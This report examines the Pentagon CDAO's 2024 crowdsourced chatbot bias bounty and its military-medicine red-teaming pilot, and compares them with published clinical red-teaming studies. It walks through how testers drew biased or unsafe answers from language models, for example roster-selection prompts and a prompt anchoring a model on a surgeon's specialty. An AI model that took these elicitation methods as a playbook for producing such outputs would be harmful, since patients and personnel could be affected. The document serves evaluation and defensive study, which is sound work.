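# The Pentagon's Crowdsourced Red-Teaming of Chatbots for Military Medicine

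## The Pentagon's AI office and its 2024 bias bounty

In the medical pilot of the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), more than 200 military clinicians and health analysts looked for faults in three chatbots that might one day summarize clinical notes or give medical advice. The Defense Health Agency (DHA), which runs military hospitals and clinics, reported in *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) that the pilot took place in the fall of 2024. On January 2, 2025, the department announced over 800 findings, meaning reported instances of a possible fault or bias, but its release, *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* (2025), gave almost no detail about them.

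The pilot belonged to the CDAO's Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming Assurance Program (CAIRT). "Assurance" is the department's word for the testing and documentation meant to justify confidence that an AI system works as intended. The CDAO had tried crowdsourced testing before, in early 2024, with a bounty that paid members of the public to show bias in a chatbot. The bounty is in some ways easier to study than the medical pilot, mainly because the winner described it at length, and with some annoyance, in a blog post.

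### The office, and why it wanted a crowd

The CDAO became operational in June 2022 to bring data, analytics and AI into use across the department. Its Responsible AI division handled the risks. The division's work covered technical tools, best practices, training, and advice to the rest of the department, according to a biography of its chief, Matthew Johnson, for the University of Pennsylvania event PRECISE Industry Day. Johnson, who has a doctorate in philosophy, was acting chief when the division launched the 2024 bounty, and he later led the medical pilot for the CDAO.

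By 2023 much of the worry concerned large language models. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and answers prompts in writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. The department had set up a task force that year to look for military uses, and by November a CDAO official had counted more than 180, as Nextgov reported in *Pentagon's new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems*. Nobody can check an LLM against every input, since it accepts any sentence a person can type. Testers instead use red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that its faults are found before anyone relies on it.

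A small team of specialists can do that, and often does. The CDAO used a crowd because many people produce a lot of test data and bring different concerns to it. A nurse, for example, will think of different questions than a personnel officer. The White House science office had made much the same argument after a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023. In *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023), the White House wrote that finding discriminatory behavior in these systems requires continued testing by people with different backgrounds and expertise.

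The Pentagon also had a model in Hack the Pentagon, which it launched in 2016. *Hacking the Pentagon*, by the U.S. Digital Service, calls it the federal government's first bug bounty, an offer of money to outsiders who lawfully find and report security flaws. A bias bounty offers money for finding biased output instead. Rumman Chowdhury and Jutta Williams had run the first one at Twitter, according to OECD OPSI's *Algorithmic Bias Bounties*, an entry that their nonprofit, Bias Buccaneers, supplied for an international collection of public-sector innovations. They argued there that earlier ways of auditing algorithms were top-down and opaque, that a company may be unable to find qualified people to audit a system before it goes into use, and that prizes would attract such people.

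The comparison with security is imperfect, though, because a website's owner can confirm a reported break-in by repeating the steps, while whether a chatbot's paragraph is biased is a matter of judgment. With a crowd, somebody has to make that judgment hundreds of times, quickly, for money. This caused most of the problems in the 2024 bounty.

### From the call for contractors to the launch

The CDAO sought a vendor in July 2023. Edwards reported on the notice on July 13 in *CDAO Issues Industry Call for AI Bias Bounty Program* (2023), and companies had until July 21 to submit a short "discovery paper". According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon looking for contractors to set up AI 'bias bounty' programs* (2023), the vendor would adapt the model to the task, publicize the bounty, recruit and vet participants, give them technical support, judge their submissions, and suggest ways to reduce any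 bias they found. It would also prepare the department to run such programs without help. The CDAO reserved the right to make one award, several, or none.

On January 29, 2024, the CDAO announced two bounties in *CDAO Launches First DoD AI Bias Bounty* (2024), which named "ConductorAI-Bugcrowd" and BiasBounty.AI as partners. ConductorAI was a software firm with expertise in auditing AI. Bugcrowd runs a platform on which companies post bug bounties, and it already held a contract for the Pentagon's own. The two companies ran the first contest together. Anyone could register, even without coding experience. The release gave the closing date as February 27, but the event's website gave March 11, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon kicks off public bounty for biased chatbots*.

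The prize money totaled $24,000. In its release, the CDAO referred only to "open source chatbots", and the winner also mentioned an open-source LLM without naming it. Without the name, readers cannot try the same prompts on the same system, which matters because models differ a good deal in how they handle questions about sex or race.

The organizers also narrowed the definition of bias for the contest. In July 2023 the CDAO had defined it as the systematic errors an AI system makes because of "incorrect assumptions of various types", which would cover a model that consistently misreads dosages or underestimates distances. In the brief for participants, which Nextgov quoted, ConductorAI and Bugcrowd instead adopted "the legal notion of bias", meaning output with a disproportionate impact on a federally protected class. A protected class is a group that US law shields from discrimination,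 such as one defined by race, sex, age or pregnancy.

The narrower wording helps by giving participants a list to work from and tying the results to duties the department already has. But disproportionate impact is a property of many decisions, not one. A hiring test has it if the test rejects women at a much higher rate than men, which can't be seen from a single applicant. A bounty participant submits only one conversation or a handful. The brief then described AI bias as "prejudice or unfair inaccuracies" in a model's behavior, which a single answer can show, so participants and judges had two different standards to work with.

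### How the contest ran

The fullest account is *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*, by the winner, a security researcher named Keith who worked at GitHub and blogs as securingdev. The description below of the procedure and its failings relies on his account alone.

The contest had two rounds. The first 35 participants to produce five valid findings qualified for the second round, where they competed for prize money, most of which went to the top three. If all 35 places were filled, the judges had accepted at least 175 findings before the second round began. The winner submitted 150 findings over the whole contest.

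Participants worked in a chat window connected to the model. Their prompts had to involve "conceivable but notional" uses in the Defense Department, so getting the model to tell an offensive joke was not enough. The winner gave it a roster and asked who should go to officer training, or a set of whistleblower complaints and asked which to escalate. When an answer seemed to favor or disfavor a protected class, the participant pressed a button in the window to file a report. Bugcrowd's triage team, which sorts incoming reports, then tried to reproduce the result and gave it a priority. ConductorAI scored it on a rubric. Some reports also went to "the client" for a ruling. A finding rejected at any of these stages was marked "Not Applicable".

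By his account, the model failed often and mostly in predictable ways. He wrote that it "absolutely discriminated against pregnant women" but did not describe the prompts. It tended to treat superior officers as men, answering "yes, sir!" When he asked which companies' proposals should move forward and included details about the chief executives, it regularly chose companies led by men with traditionally Anglo-Saxon names. It put women in human resources and men in software development.

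In one case close to military medicine, the model was asked to pick candidates for a research project involving medicine. It favored young men, even though the prompt told it to choose a diverse group because a range of factors might affect how well the project's product worked in the field. A medical trial that enrolls only the healthiest people can miss how a treatment works in everyone else, so this preference would do practical harm as well as being unfair. The winner concluded from results like this that no instruction in a prompt can remove a bias that comes from the training data, but his evidence does not establish that. He saw instructions fail on only one model, and the contest covered only the model's answers, which cannot show where a bias comes from.

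He gives no rates for any of this. He lists things he chose from what he saw the model do, and his prize depended on finding them. The list is useful for deciding where to look, which a sponsor can reasonably expect from a bounty, but a hospital or personnel office can't use it to estimate how often the model would go wrong in ordinary use.

### The trouble with triage

The winner found the judging harder to deal with than the model. He wrote that the organizers initially had no taxonomy for scoring findings and no clear guidelines for deciding whether an answer was biased. This was partly by design. Bugcrowd later described its work for the CDAO as including "documenting how data bias flaws should be classified and prioritized by severity", along with a method for detecting them. The organizers were developing the rules that determined participants' prize money while the contest was under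 way.

He complained that triage rejected answers containing words such as "might", "may" or "likely", so a report that the model had described women as likely to be caretakers in the home did not count. Other findings passed the reproduction step, but he was then told, without explanation, that the client did not see bias in the output. He was angriest about the qualifying round, in which Bugcrowd had put about a dozen of his findings one priority level below what ConductorAI's rubric implied. When he asked for a correction, the findings were moved to "Not Applicable" instead.

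The last of these is hard to defend, if it happened as he tells it. The rule about hedged language is more debatable. A judge with hundreds of reports to review needs some quick test, and a sentence saying that women may be caretakers is a weak case under the brief's legal definition because it doesn't allot anything to anyone. But chatbots routinely hedge, so a rule that excuses every hedged stereotype excludes much of what a real user would read, including some text that would affect what that user did next.

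Such a rule also encourages participants to make the model choose, such as three names from five or one proposal from four, because soft statements earn nothing. Just before the second round, ConductorAI changed some of the rules to steer people toward the kinds of findings it wanted. In response, the winner began recording his tests on video to show that the results were repeatable. He also showed the triage team how to restore the formatting of his prompts with a free chatbot, and thought his reports went through faster after that.

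In one rejected report, a participant asked the model what policies the department would have to change if the law on abortion changed. The model refused, then got stuck repeating the word "rules". Triage marked the report "Not Applicable" as a finding of bias, which seems right, since such a loop doesn't disfavor anyone in particular. Anyone planning to use the model would still want to know about this fault, and the report might have had a better chance of being accepted under the CDAO's July 2023 wording.

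The winner was irritated, but he credited the organizers with trying something new and described his debriefing with the two companies as cordial. He urged them to explain their rulings and to announce when they had seen enough of one kind of finding. His criticism of the scoring is a little more credible because he came first and had less reason than most to complain.

### Three names out of five

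The strongest evidence in his post is that he could make the model select the same three people out of five, ten times in a row. He wrote that this would happen by chance less than 0.06% of the time, and he took it as clear proof of bias.

There are ten ways to choose three people from five. If the model picked a trio at random each time, with every trio equally likely, each of the nine picks after the first would have a one-in-ten chance of matching it. The chance that all ten agree would therefore be (1/10)⁹, or one in a billion. His bound is correct but very loose, and he does not show how he got it. He may have raised 3/5 to the tenth power, which is the chance that one given person makes the list every time, and misplaced a decimal point, since the result is 0.6%.

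A smaller number would not help the argument, because the calculation only shows that the model was not choosing at random, which nobody thought it was. An LLM builds its answer a piece at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how freely it picks among the likely continuations at each step. At a temperature of zero it always takes the most likely one, so the same prompt gives practically the same answer on every run. Even at higher settings, it will pick a continuation that is much more likely than the others most of the time. A model that ranked the five people purely on their service records would therefore repeat itself ten times out of ten, and so would a model that always took the first three names on the list. Repetition shows that the model has some rule, but not whether the rule involves sex, race or pregnancy.

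To find out whether a protected characteristic affects a chatbot's answer, the tester has to change only that characteristic. For example, the tester could write two versions of a roster of five candidates, identical except that in one version a captain with a good record is pregnant. If the captain makes the chatbot's list in only one version, pregnancy may be the reason. The difference may also be random variation if the temperature is above zero, so one pair is not enough.

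Suppose a tester does this with 20 different rosters, and the captain's place changes between the two versions in ten of them. If pregnancy made no difference, each change would be due to random sampling and equally likely to go either way. The chance that the pregnant captain would lose the place in all ten would then be (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. That is far less extreme than one in a billion, but it is evidence about the effect of pregnancy. A careful tester would also shuffle the order of the names, in case the model favors those at the top of a list.

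The winner knew the principle, and describes arriving at something like the scientific method, holding "a bunch of factors constant" while varying the thing under test. Some of the findings he recorded may well have met this standard, but the figure he published comes from the repetition alone. A triage team with no settled guidelines could easily have accepted repeatability as proof of bias, because Bugcrowd's experience was in security, where a flaw that anyone can reproduce is usually real.

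### What came of it, and the missing second bounty

At the launch, Craig Martell, then head of the CDAO, said the outcome "could powerfully impact" the department's AI policies. The organizers later praised the exercise but reported no results in their statements. On April 16, 2024, Bugcrowd (2024) announced a commercial service for finding bias in LLMs and presented its work for the CDAO as a test of the service. In the same press release, ConductorAI's founder, Zach Long, called the partnership "highly successful" and a foundation for future bias bounties. Neither company gave the number of valid findings, the kinds of bias or the severity scale. In its announcement of the medical pilot, the CDAO called the earlier exercise "valuable" without elaborating.

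The CDAO had said a second bounty would "soon follow" but gave no date, and published sources don't settle whether it took place. In January 2025 the Department of Defense mentioned only one earlier CAIRT exercise with a financial bounty, which it dated to the spring of 2024. Healthcare IT News, in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*, took this to be the contest on open-source chatbots. That is the likelier reading, although the contest opened in January and closed in February or March, which fits "spring" only loosely. DefenseScoop, which had covered both the call for contractors and the launch, lists no later story on the subject. This is weak evidence that the second bounty didn't take place, because the CDAO had described only the first as public, and reporters might not have covered a closed one.

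Humane Intelligence, which ran the medical pilot for the CDAO, has a documented link to BiasBounty.AI, the other partner named at the launch of the 2024 bounty. Humane Intelligence started in 2022 as Bias Buccaneers and officially changed its name in 2024, according to its *Our History & Milestones*. In its OECD OPSI entry of January 2023, Bias Buccaneers gave BiasBounty.AI as its website. The people behind the medical pilot were therefore on the CDAO's list of partners from the first day of the 2024 bounty. The pilot may have been the second bounty under another name, but this link does not prove it.

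The sources do not show whether the second bounty took place. The CDAO did not say which partner would run it. When the department announced the medical pilot, it did not call it a bounty or mention prizes, and it distinguished the pilot from the earlier exercise that had offered money. DefenseScoop's *CDAO exposes 'biases that could impact the military's healthcare system'*, for which a reporter questioned a department spokesperson, does not describe the pilot as the second bounty either. The CDAO may have turned the plan into the pilot, dropped it, or held the second bounty without announcing it.

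Humane Intelligence also started its own series of ten bias bounties with support from Google.org, offering $10,000 in prizes for the first. These bounties were open to the public and had no stated connection with the Pentagon.

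## The military medicine exercise: design, participants and reported findings

The medical pilot had a narrower subject than the 2024 bounty and very different participants. Almost all public information about it comes from the Pentagon: the release of January 2, 2025, a paragraph in the DHA's review of the year, and a spokesperson's answers to a DefenseScoop reporter. The release and the DHA's paragraph give the same figures in nearly the same words, so they count as one source for those figures.

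### The sponsor, the organizer and their partners

The CDAO sponsored the pilot to find out how chatbots might fail in military medicine before anyone used them there. In the release, the Department of Defense promised benchmark datasets for judging future vendors and tools, and said the findings would help shape its policies on generative AI. Johnson called the program "an essential pathfinder for generating a mass of testing data" and credited it with "validating mitigation options", meaning ways to reduce the faults. The department did not describe any mitigation that the participants tried.

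The department presented further testing of this kind as critical to the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which the CDAO had launched in mid-December 2024 to get AI into use faster. The CDAO was therefore both promoting and testing these systems. That arrangement is common and doesn't make the results wrong, but it is a reason to want more detail than a press release usually gives.

Humane Intelligence ran the exercise. The release names two partners, the DHA and the Program Executive Office, Defense Healthcare Management Systems (PEO DHMS), which buys the military's electronic health record systems. It does not describe what each organization did. A tool that summarizes notes would presumably have to run inside the health record, which would explain PEO DHMS's interest.

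The Defense Health Agency's review of 2024 gives a slightly different account, in which the Pentagon's health affairs office, which oversees the department's health policy, completed the exercise with the CDAO. The review does not mention Humane Intelligence or PEO DHMS. Each office probably described the project from its own perspective. The health affairs office had a stake in the result, since its January 2024 inventory had counted over 120 active AI projects across military medicine, including language-processing tools for reviewing clinical notes.

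The department called Humane Intelligence "a tech company", which is very likely a mistake. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) call it a nonprofit in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, and three of them worked there, including its co-founder, Rumman Chowdhury. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center also calls it a nonprofit in its profile of her, *Rumman Chowdhury*. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Humane Intelligence* has the same description as the release, "building a community of practice around algorithmic evaluations", but with "tech nonprofit" in place of "tech company". The wording matters mostly because a reader might suspect that the organizer had a product to sell. But nonprofits also charge for their work, and the department did not say what it paid or how it chose the group.

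In September and October 2024, Humane Intelligence ran a public exercise with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, in which 457 people enrolled. Later in October, a group drawn from that exercise's 30 highest scorers tested office software at a security conference, with a US government partner that the paper by Kennedy and colleagues does not name. The medical pilot involved different testers and different systems. The paper covers public exercises and omits the medical pilot.

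### Two uses, and how each can fail

In clinical note summarization, a clinician gives the chatbot the notes on a patient and gets back a shorter version. A medical advisory chatbot answers questions about symptoms or treatment. The department did not say who would be asking those questions. The spokesperson's phrase, "seeking clinical advice", could describe either a doctor checking a dose or a soldier with a sore knee. The risks differ because a doctor will catch some bad answers that a patient won't.

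In an invented case, a 38-year-old sergeant comes to a clinic with an infected cut. Her record holds twelve notes, including one from six years ago about her throat swelling after a dose of penicillin. The chatbot's summary covers her knee surgery, blood pressure and current prescriptions but omits the allergy. A doctor who reads only the summary prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, which could make her stop breathing. Every sentence in the summary is true, so the doctor can't tell from it that the allergy is missing. Someone would have to read all twelve notes to catch the omission, and the chatbot was supposed to make that unnecessary.

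A month later, the same sergeant types into an advisory chatbot that she has had nausea and pressure in her chest since her morning run. The chatbot suggests anxiety and tells her to rest. When a male sergeant of the same age types the same words, it tells him to go to an emergency room. The advice she received is bad medicine by itself, but a tester can detect the bias only by running both versions more than once, as with the pregnant captain on the roster.

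Medicine complicates that test because a patient's sex sometimes should change the advice. If a 25-year-old woman reports sharp pain low in the abdomen, a good chatbot should raise the possibility of pregnancy, but it shouldn't do so for a man. A difference between two answers therefore needs investigation, and it takes clinical knowledge to decide whether it is a bias. This seems the best argument for using clinicians here instead of the public. A triage team with a background in software security could not have judged these differences reliably either.

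Neither use had been deployed. The department called both "prospective" and said they would follow the required risk practices if it ever fielded them and they fell under the White House budget office's memorandum M-24-10. Some press reports were less precise. DefenseScoop wrote of "real-world use cases" and cited a different document, the White House's national security memo on AI. Healthcare IT News combined two statements, implying that the findings might improve care "by adhering to" risk practices. In the department's release, the commitment to those practices applies to future products, not to the findings.

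### The design, as far as the department disclosed it

The spokesperson told DefenseScoop that internal and external reviewers went over the plan before the exercise began, but did not name them. The organizers then announced the pilot and invited clinicians and analysts from the Military Health System who expressed interest. Those invited worked for the DHA, the armed services, or the Uniformed Services University of the Health Sciences, which trains military doctors. The exercise recruited from inside the department, rather than from outside hackers or members of the public as in the 2024 bounty.

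Participation was voluntary. The spokesperson also said that the team had designed the exercise to minimize selection bias, but that is hard to do with volunteers, who probably know more about chatbots than their colleagues do, or like or distrust them more. The organizers may have balanced the group afterwards by specialty or service, but the spokesperson did not describe any such step. Selection bias hardly matters for finding individual faults, because an omitted allergy is a fault whoever notices it, but it matters more for the range of faults found. If few psychiatrists signed up, for example, few people would have asked the models about suicide risk.

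Participants were told to simulate realistic tasks, such as summarizing a patient's record or asking for clinical advice, and to use fictional cases. DefenseScoop's introduction refers to protecting privacy "while using applicable clinical records", but the spokesperson quoted in the same article said the cases were fictional and excluded "actual patient data".

Invented cases protect patients, and they let the person writing the case plant a trap, knowing the right answer. But real records are long and untidy, with paragraphs that clinicians have copied forward from visit to visit, abbreviations that mean different things in different departments, and notes that contradict each other. Volunteers will seldom write a fictional record that long or untidy. The pilot may therefore have understated how often the models fail at summarizing, the task that long, untidy records affect most.

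It is also unclear how hard the participants were trying to make the chatbots fail. The department described the method as adversarial, while the spokesperson described people acting out ordinary work. Faults that appear in response to ordinary requests suggest more serious, or at least more frequent, trouble in daily use than faults that a clinician needed twenty minutes of prompting to produce. The department has not published the participants' exact instructions, which would help to settle the question.

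Later research gives some idea of how much a red-teaming exercise's instructions could matter. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, took the instructions from five real exercises with human testers and rewrote them for three kinds of harm, each at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. They had one language model write 100 attacks for each version and tried every attack on five other models, for 22,500 attempts in all. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named the harm either very broadly or very precisely than when they fell in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they defined the harm.

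The last two results are less certain than the first because the examples and definitions were part of only five original texts, which also differ in other ways. The attacker was also a program, and nurses may respond to wording differently. Still, if a definition in the instructions can lower the yield, the total from any exercise depends partly on how the organizers wrote the instructions. Feffer and colleagues conclude that results without their instructions are "uninterpretable". That seems about right for a total reported alone, but it goes too far for a single finding, which a doctor can judge by reading the conversation.

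The organizers kept the participants anonymous, which makes sense in the military, where a captain might hesitate to criticize a tool that a general likes. They also masked the names of the three LLMs, which the department described only as "popular" or, in the DHA's version, as three of the most popular.

### What the department reported and what it left out

Over 200 people took part, and the exercise produced over 800 findings of "potential vulnerabilities and biases", or about four per person. The number per person may have varied widely, since the winner of the 2024 bounty submitted 150 by himself.

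The word "potential" leaves open how many of the 800 were real faults. Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025) kept the word, but MeriTalk's *CDAO Identifies More Than 800 Medical AI Vulnerabilities* left it out. The department also left it out elsewhere in its release, where it credited Humane Intelligence with having detected "specific system vulnerabilities".

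Demographic bias is the only kind of fault that has become public. The spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the findings revealed biases that could affect the military's healthcare system, "such as bias related to demographics", but did not give an example. It is unclear from this phrase whether the bias involved sex, race, age or something else, or how many findings it describes.

The department did not name the models or say how many conversations the participants held with them. It gave no severity ratings and, apart from the remark about demographics, no categories of findings. It did not divide the findings between the two uses or among the three models, although it said that the exercise "compared" the models. It also did not explain how anyone confirmed a finding, so the total may include only findings that a second clinician reviewed, or it may include every report that a participant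 filed.

When DefenseScoop asked for the names and makers of the models, the spokesperson answered that the organizers had masked them "to prevent bias and ensure data anonymity during the evaluation". Masking is a sound way to prevent bias, since testers who know that an answer comes from a famous company may judge it more leniently or more harshly. Drug trials also hide which patients received the real treatment, but researchers reveal this when the trial ends. By January 2025 the evaluation was over, and disclosure could no longer influence the testers. The need for anonymity is harder to understand, since a model has no privacy to protect. The department may have promised the vendors confidentiality, or wanted to avoid embarrassing companies it hoped to buy from, but it has not said so.

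Masking doesn't explain the other omissions, because the department could have published results for models A, B and C without naming anyone. It could also have given the number of conversations, the severity ratings and the method of confirmation in a paragraph. There is a decent argument for keeping the prompts secret, because developers could train their models on them and spoil a future test. The department did not make that argument, and it would not justify withholding totals.

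Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found thirteen ways in which instructions and set-ups vary. Their list gives a rough measure of how much information is missing about the medical pilot. The department has disclosed something about five of the thirteen: the subject area, the participants' expertise, the kind of system tested, the rules of conduct, and the incentives, if the word "voluntary" counts as disclosing them. It has disclosed nothing useful about the length of the instructions, whether they included examples or definitions of harm, who judged the answers and how, what form the reports took, how much time people had, or whether they worked together or alone.

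### Beside the 2024 bounty

| | 2024 bounty | Medical pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Anyone who registered | Over 200 clinicians and analysts from the Military Health System |
| Pay | $24,000 in prizes | Voluntary; no payment mentioned |
| Models | Open-source, unnamed | Three "popular" LLMs, unnamed |
| What counted as a finding | Bias concerning a protected class, in a plausible Defense Department task, accepted by triage | "Potential vulnerabilities and biases"; criteria undisclosed |
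| What became public | No results from the organizers; a long account by the winner | Two totals and a remark about demographic bias |

The pilot's wording is broader than the bounty's. A "vulnerability" could include the dropped allergy, which harms the patient whatever group she belongs to and which the bounty's triage team would have had to reject. The broader scope is better for medicine, but it means that the 800 findings are not comparable with the bounty's, because the bounty's judges were strict, sometimes unreasonably, about what they accepted.

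In the January 2025 release, the department described the earlier bounty as a CAIRT exercise, so by then the CDAO counted both as parts of one program. That description does not show whether the two shared a rubric, a severity scale or a definition of bias, or whether Humane Intelligence ever saw what Bugcrowd and ConductorAI had worked out about classifying findings. The department did not mention any changes it had made because of the bounty.

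The medical pilot offered no prize money, which probably prevented some of the disputes that arose in the bounty contest. Nobody in the pilot could lose a place in a second round because a reviewer disliked the word "may". But outsiders know how the bounty contest worked because its aggrieved winner wrote a blog post about it. A similar account of the medical pilot is much less likely, because its participants were anonymous government staff with no prize to dispute.

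## How published exercises report their findings

The department reported 800 findings but has not disclosed how many conversations the testers held with the models. A hospital choosing a chatbot would want to know the share of answers that go wrong, which nobody can calculate without knowing how many answers the testers examined. If each of the medical pilot's 200 participants held 20 conversations, the total would be 4,000, or 20 findings per 100 conversations. If each held 200, the total would be 40,000, or 2 findings per 100.

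Even with the right denominator, a failure rate from red-teaming would only describe use by people who were looking for faults. A tester who gets a bad answer about penicillin will try five more drugs instead of moving on to the next patient, as a doctor on an ordinary shift would. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures ordinary use separately. Its ARIA program for evaluating AI systems pairs red-teaming with field testing, in which people use the system for a normal purpose.

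A total count of findings also does not account for duplicates or severity. If fifty clinicians each report that a model drops allergies from its summaries, the total rises by fifty for one fault. The repetition suggests that the fault is easy to trigger, but readers may mistake the total for the number of distinct problems. The total also gives a dropped allergy the same weight as a clumsy sentence.

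### Two exercises with clinicians

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest published match to the medical pilot, a workshop with 80 participants. Each team had at least one physician and one computer scientist. The teams wrote difficult but realistic requests, using invented patient notes. The organizers ruled out artificial commands, such as telling the model to be a racist doctor.

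The researchers ran the resulting 376 prompts through late-2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 with internet access, and later through GPT-4o, producing 1,504 answers. Two medical students judged each answer, and a third broke ties. They marked an answer inappropriate if following it could harm a patient, or if it exposed private information, contained a factual error or spread a stereotype.

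Of all the answers, 303 (20.1%) were judged inappropriate. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 16.5%, and GPT-3.5 the highest, at 25.8%. When the models summarized text, one of the two uses in the medical pilot, 39 of 172 answers (22.7%) were inappropriate, compared with 72 of 448 (16.1%) for treatment plans. But the 172 answers came from only 43 prompts, too few to show that summarizing is the harder task.

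The same data could be reported in several ways. At least one version of the model failed on 178 of the 376 prompts (47%). Reviewers flagged 71 answers, under 5% of the total, as unsafe for patients. A reader told only of "over 300 findings" could not have guessed any of these figures. They also don't measure how often the model would fail in ordinary practice, because participants wrote the prompts to expose weaknesses.

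Chang and colleagues also published the prompts and answers, so a doctor can judge the faults directly. One invented note listed a cesarean section among the patient's operations, but the model's answer was that she had never been pregnant. In another test, the teams changed only the patient's race. The model's counseling advice stressed empathy for White patients but, for Black patients, documentation that would protect the doctor from a lawsuit.

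In *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare*, Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues (2025) describe a smaller workshop held on August 15, 2024, just before a conference on machine learning in healthcare. The 46 participants, 18 of them with a clinical background, spent about two hours testing four models. They played well-meaning clinicians and reported 32 prompts that drew a wrong or potentially harmful answer.

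This workshop collected faults without recording the adequate answers, and its organizers acknowledge that this rules out any estimate of how common the faults are. Their tally by model, with 18 prompts for GPT-4o and five for Llama 3, is not a reliable ranking either, because the participants preferred to use ChatGPT. The medical pilot's comparison of three models would have the same weakness if its participants could choose which one to question.

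The workshop was still useful because its examples are clear. One participant uploaded the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, labeled as before and after surgery, and GPT-4o described the second as much straighter. Another told the model to act as a joint replacement surgeon, then described a patient whose knee pain probably came from a nerve or an inflamed bursa, and the model recommended a knee replacement. Balazadeh and colleagues call this second error anchoring, because the model gave too much weight to a misleading detail in the prompt, the surgeon's specialty. A hospital could warn its staff about anchoring without knowing how often it happens.

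### Who decides what counts as a fault

Participants and judges in the 2024 bounty disagreed about what was biased, and medical experts also disagree about this. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) reports 17,099 ratings of answers by Google's medical models, mostly from physicians and from specialists in health equity, the study of unfair differences in people's health. On one mixed set of 240 questions, physicians reported bias in 7.8% of ratings and equity experts in 22.0%.

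The gap between equity experts and physicians depends on the questions, so nobody can correct for it with a fixed factor. The threefold difference did not appear on the study's main collection of questions, which its makers wrote to provoke biased answers. On those, physicians reported bias 14.1% of the time and equity experts 12.6%. Experts can also miss faults. When a model repeated the false belief that Black and White patients differ in skin thickness, only one in five physicians and one in five equity experts flagged the answer.

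The rule for combining votes can change a result even more than the choice of judges. Suppose three reviewers each independently flag 10% of answers. About 27% of answers (1 − 0.9³) become findings if one vote is enough, but fewer than 3% do if two are required. Real reviewers are not independent, so the difference would be smaller, but Pfohl and colleagues saw the same effect in their data. The medical pilot's total could therefore be several times larger or smaller under another reasonable rule.

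### What Humane Intelligence did elsewhere that fall

Humane Intelligence ran public exercises for NIST and the government of Singapore in the same months as the medical pilot. These exercises are evidence of how the group works, but no published source shows that it used the same rules for the Pentagon.

The NIST exercise enrolled 457 participants and was part of the first ARIA evaluation. According to Kennedy and colleagues, the participants attacked three LLMs. They tried to get a meal planner to give harmful food advice, a travel guide to make up facts, and a television guide to reveal plot spoilers. The spoilers stood in for information that a system should keep private. The evaluation as a whole covered seven applications from five organizations, according to NIST's report on the pilot by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues.

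NIST's questionnaire asked each red-teamer how many attacks they had tried and how many had succeeded, so that NIST could calculate a success rate. Under the evaluation plan, NIST assigned trained professionals, rather than the red-teamers, to assess the chatbots' answers.

The judging was still difficult. NIST (2025) covers 508 annotated dialogues from red-teaming, field testing and scripted prompts. Some of the judgments were calibrated, which normally means getting annotators to apply the rules the same way. Before calibration, annotators recorded 185 violations of a system's rules and 445 cases without one, and they could not tell in another 111. Violations made up 29% of the definite judgments. The calibrated set had 49 violations and 218 cases without one, so the share was 18%. The two sets may not cover the same dialogues, so calibration may not explain the whole drop. Trained annotators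 couldn't always tell whether a chatbot had broken a rule about spoilers or recipes, so clinicians will surely disagree about some medical advice.

NIST also published example scores for "Application A", "Application B" and "Application C", so at least one federal agency has released results without naming products.

In Singapore, Humane Intelligence worked with a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) gives the method and results. In November 2024, 54 specialists in language and culture from nine countries looked for cultural stereotypes in the answers of four models, and 308 people took part online in December. Participants made ordinary requests, flagged answers they thought biased, and gave their reasons. Trained annotators then used a written guide to accept or reject each flag.

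The annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 flags from the November event and 1,887 of the 3,104 from December, about 60% both times. If the medical pilot's 800 findings were unreviewed reports and reviewers accepted the same share, about 480 would remain. This is only an illustration, since someone may already have reviewed the 800, and clinicians judging medicine may differ in reliability from linguists judging stereotypes.

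The number of accepted findings per person also varied widely. The November participants produced about 25 each and the online participants about six, even though the organizer was the same and the task was much the same. The medical pilot's four per person is therefore weak evidence of how good or bad its models are.

The Singapore report shows how the rules of an exercise can shape its results. Participants earned three points for drawing out a biased answer with one prompt and only one point if they needed three. IMDA wanted short examples because they are easier to reuse in later tests. It reported that 86% of the accepted findings had taken a single prompt, and cited this as a sign that bias is easy to elicit. That may well be true, but the scoring also rewarded participants for using a single prompt.

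IMDA also misstates a denominator. It writes that 55.6% of all English prompts about race, religion and ethnicity led to a biased answer, but its table divides 115 accepted findings by 207 flagged answers. The percentage is the share of flags that annotators agreed with, and it excludes unflagged conversations in which the model behaved well. IMDA does warn readers to treat its results as "indicative signals", and it printed the table, so readers can find the error.

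The Singapore organizers hid the models' names from participants, as the medical pilot did and for much the same reason, but they published the names and versions afterwards. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a new round on leaks of private data, with over 80 participants from 14 countries.

### Newer models

Developers have replaced the chatbots of 2024 with more capable ones, so some of the medical pilot's findings probably no longer hold. When Balazadeh and colleagues repeated their 32 prompts two to four months after the workshop, many of the faults did not reappear, in some cases even on the model that had produced them. New versions can also introduce new faults. Chang and colleagues found 81 prompts, more than a fifth of their set, that GPT-3.5 answered acceptably but a later version did not.

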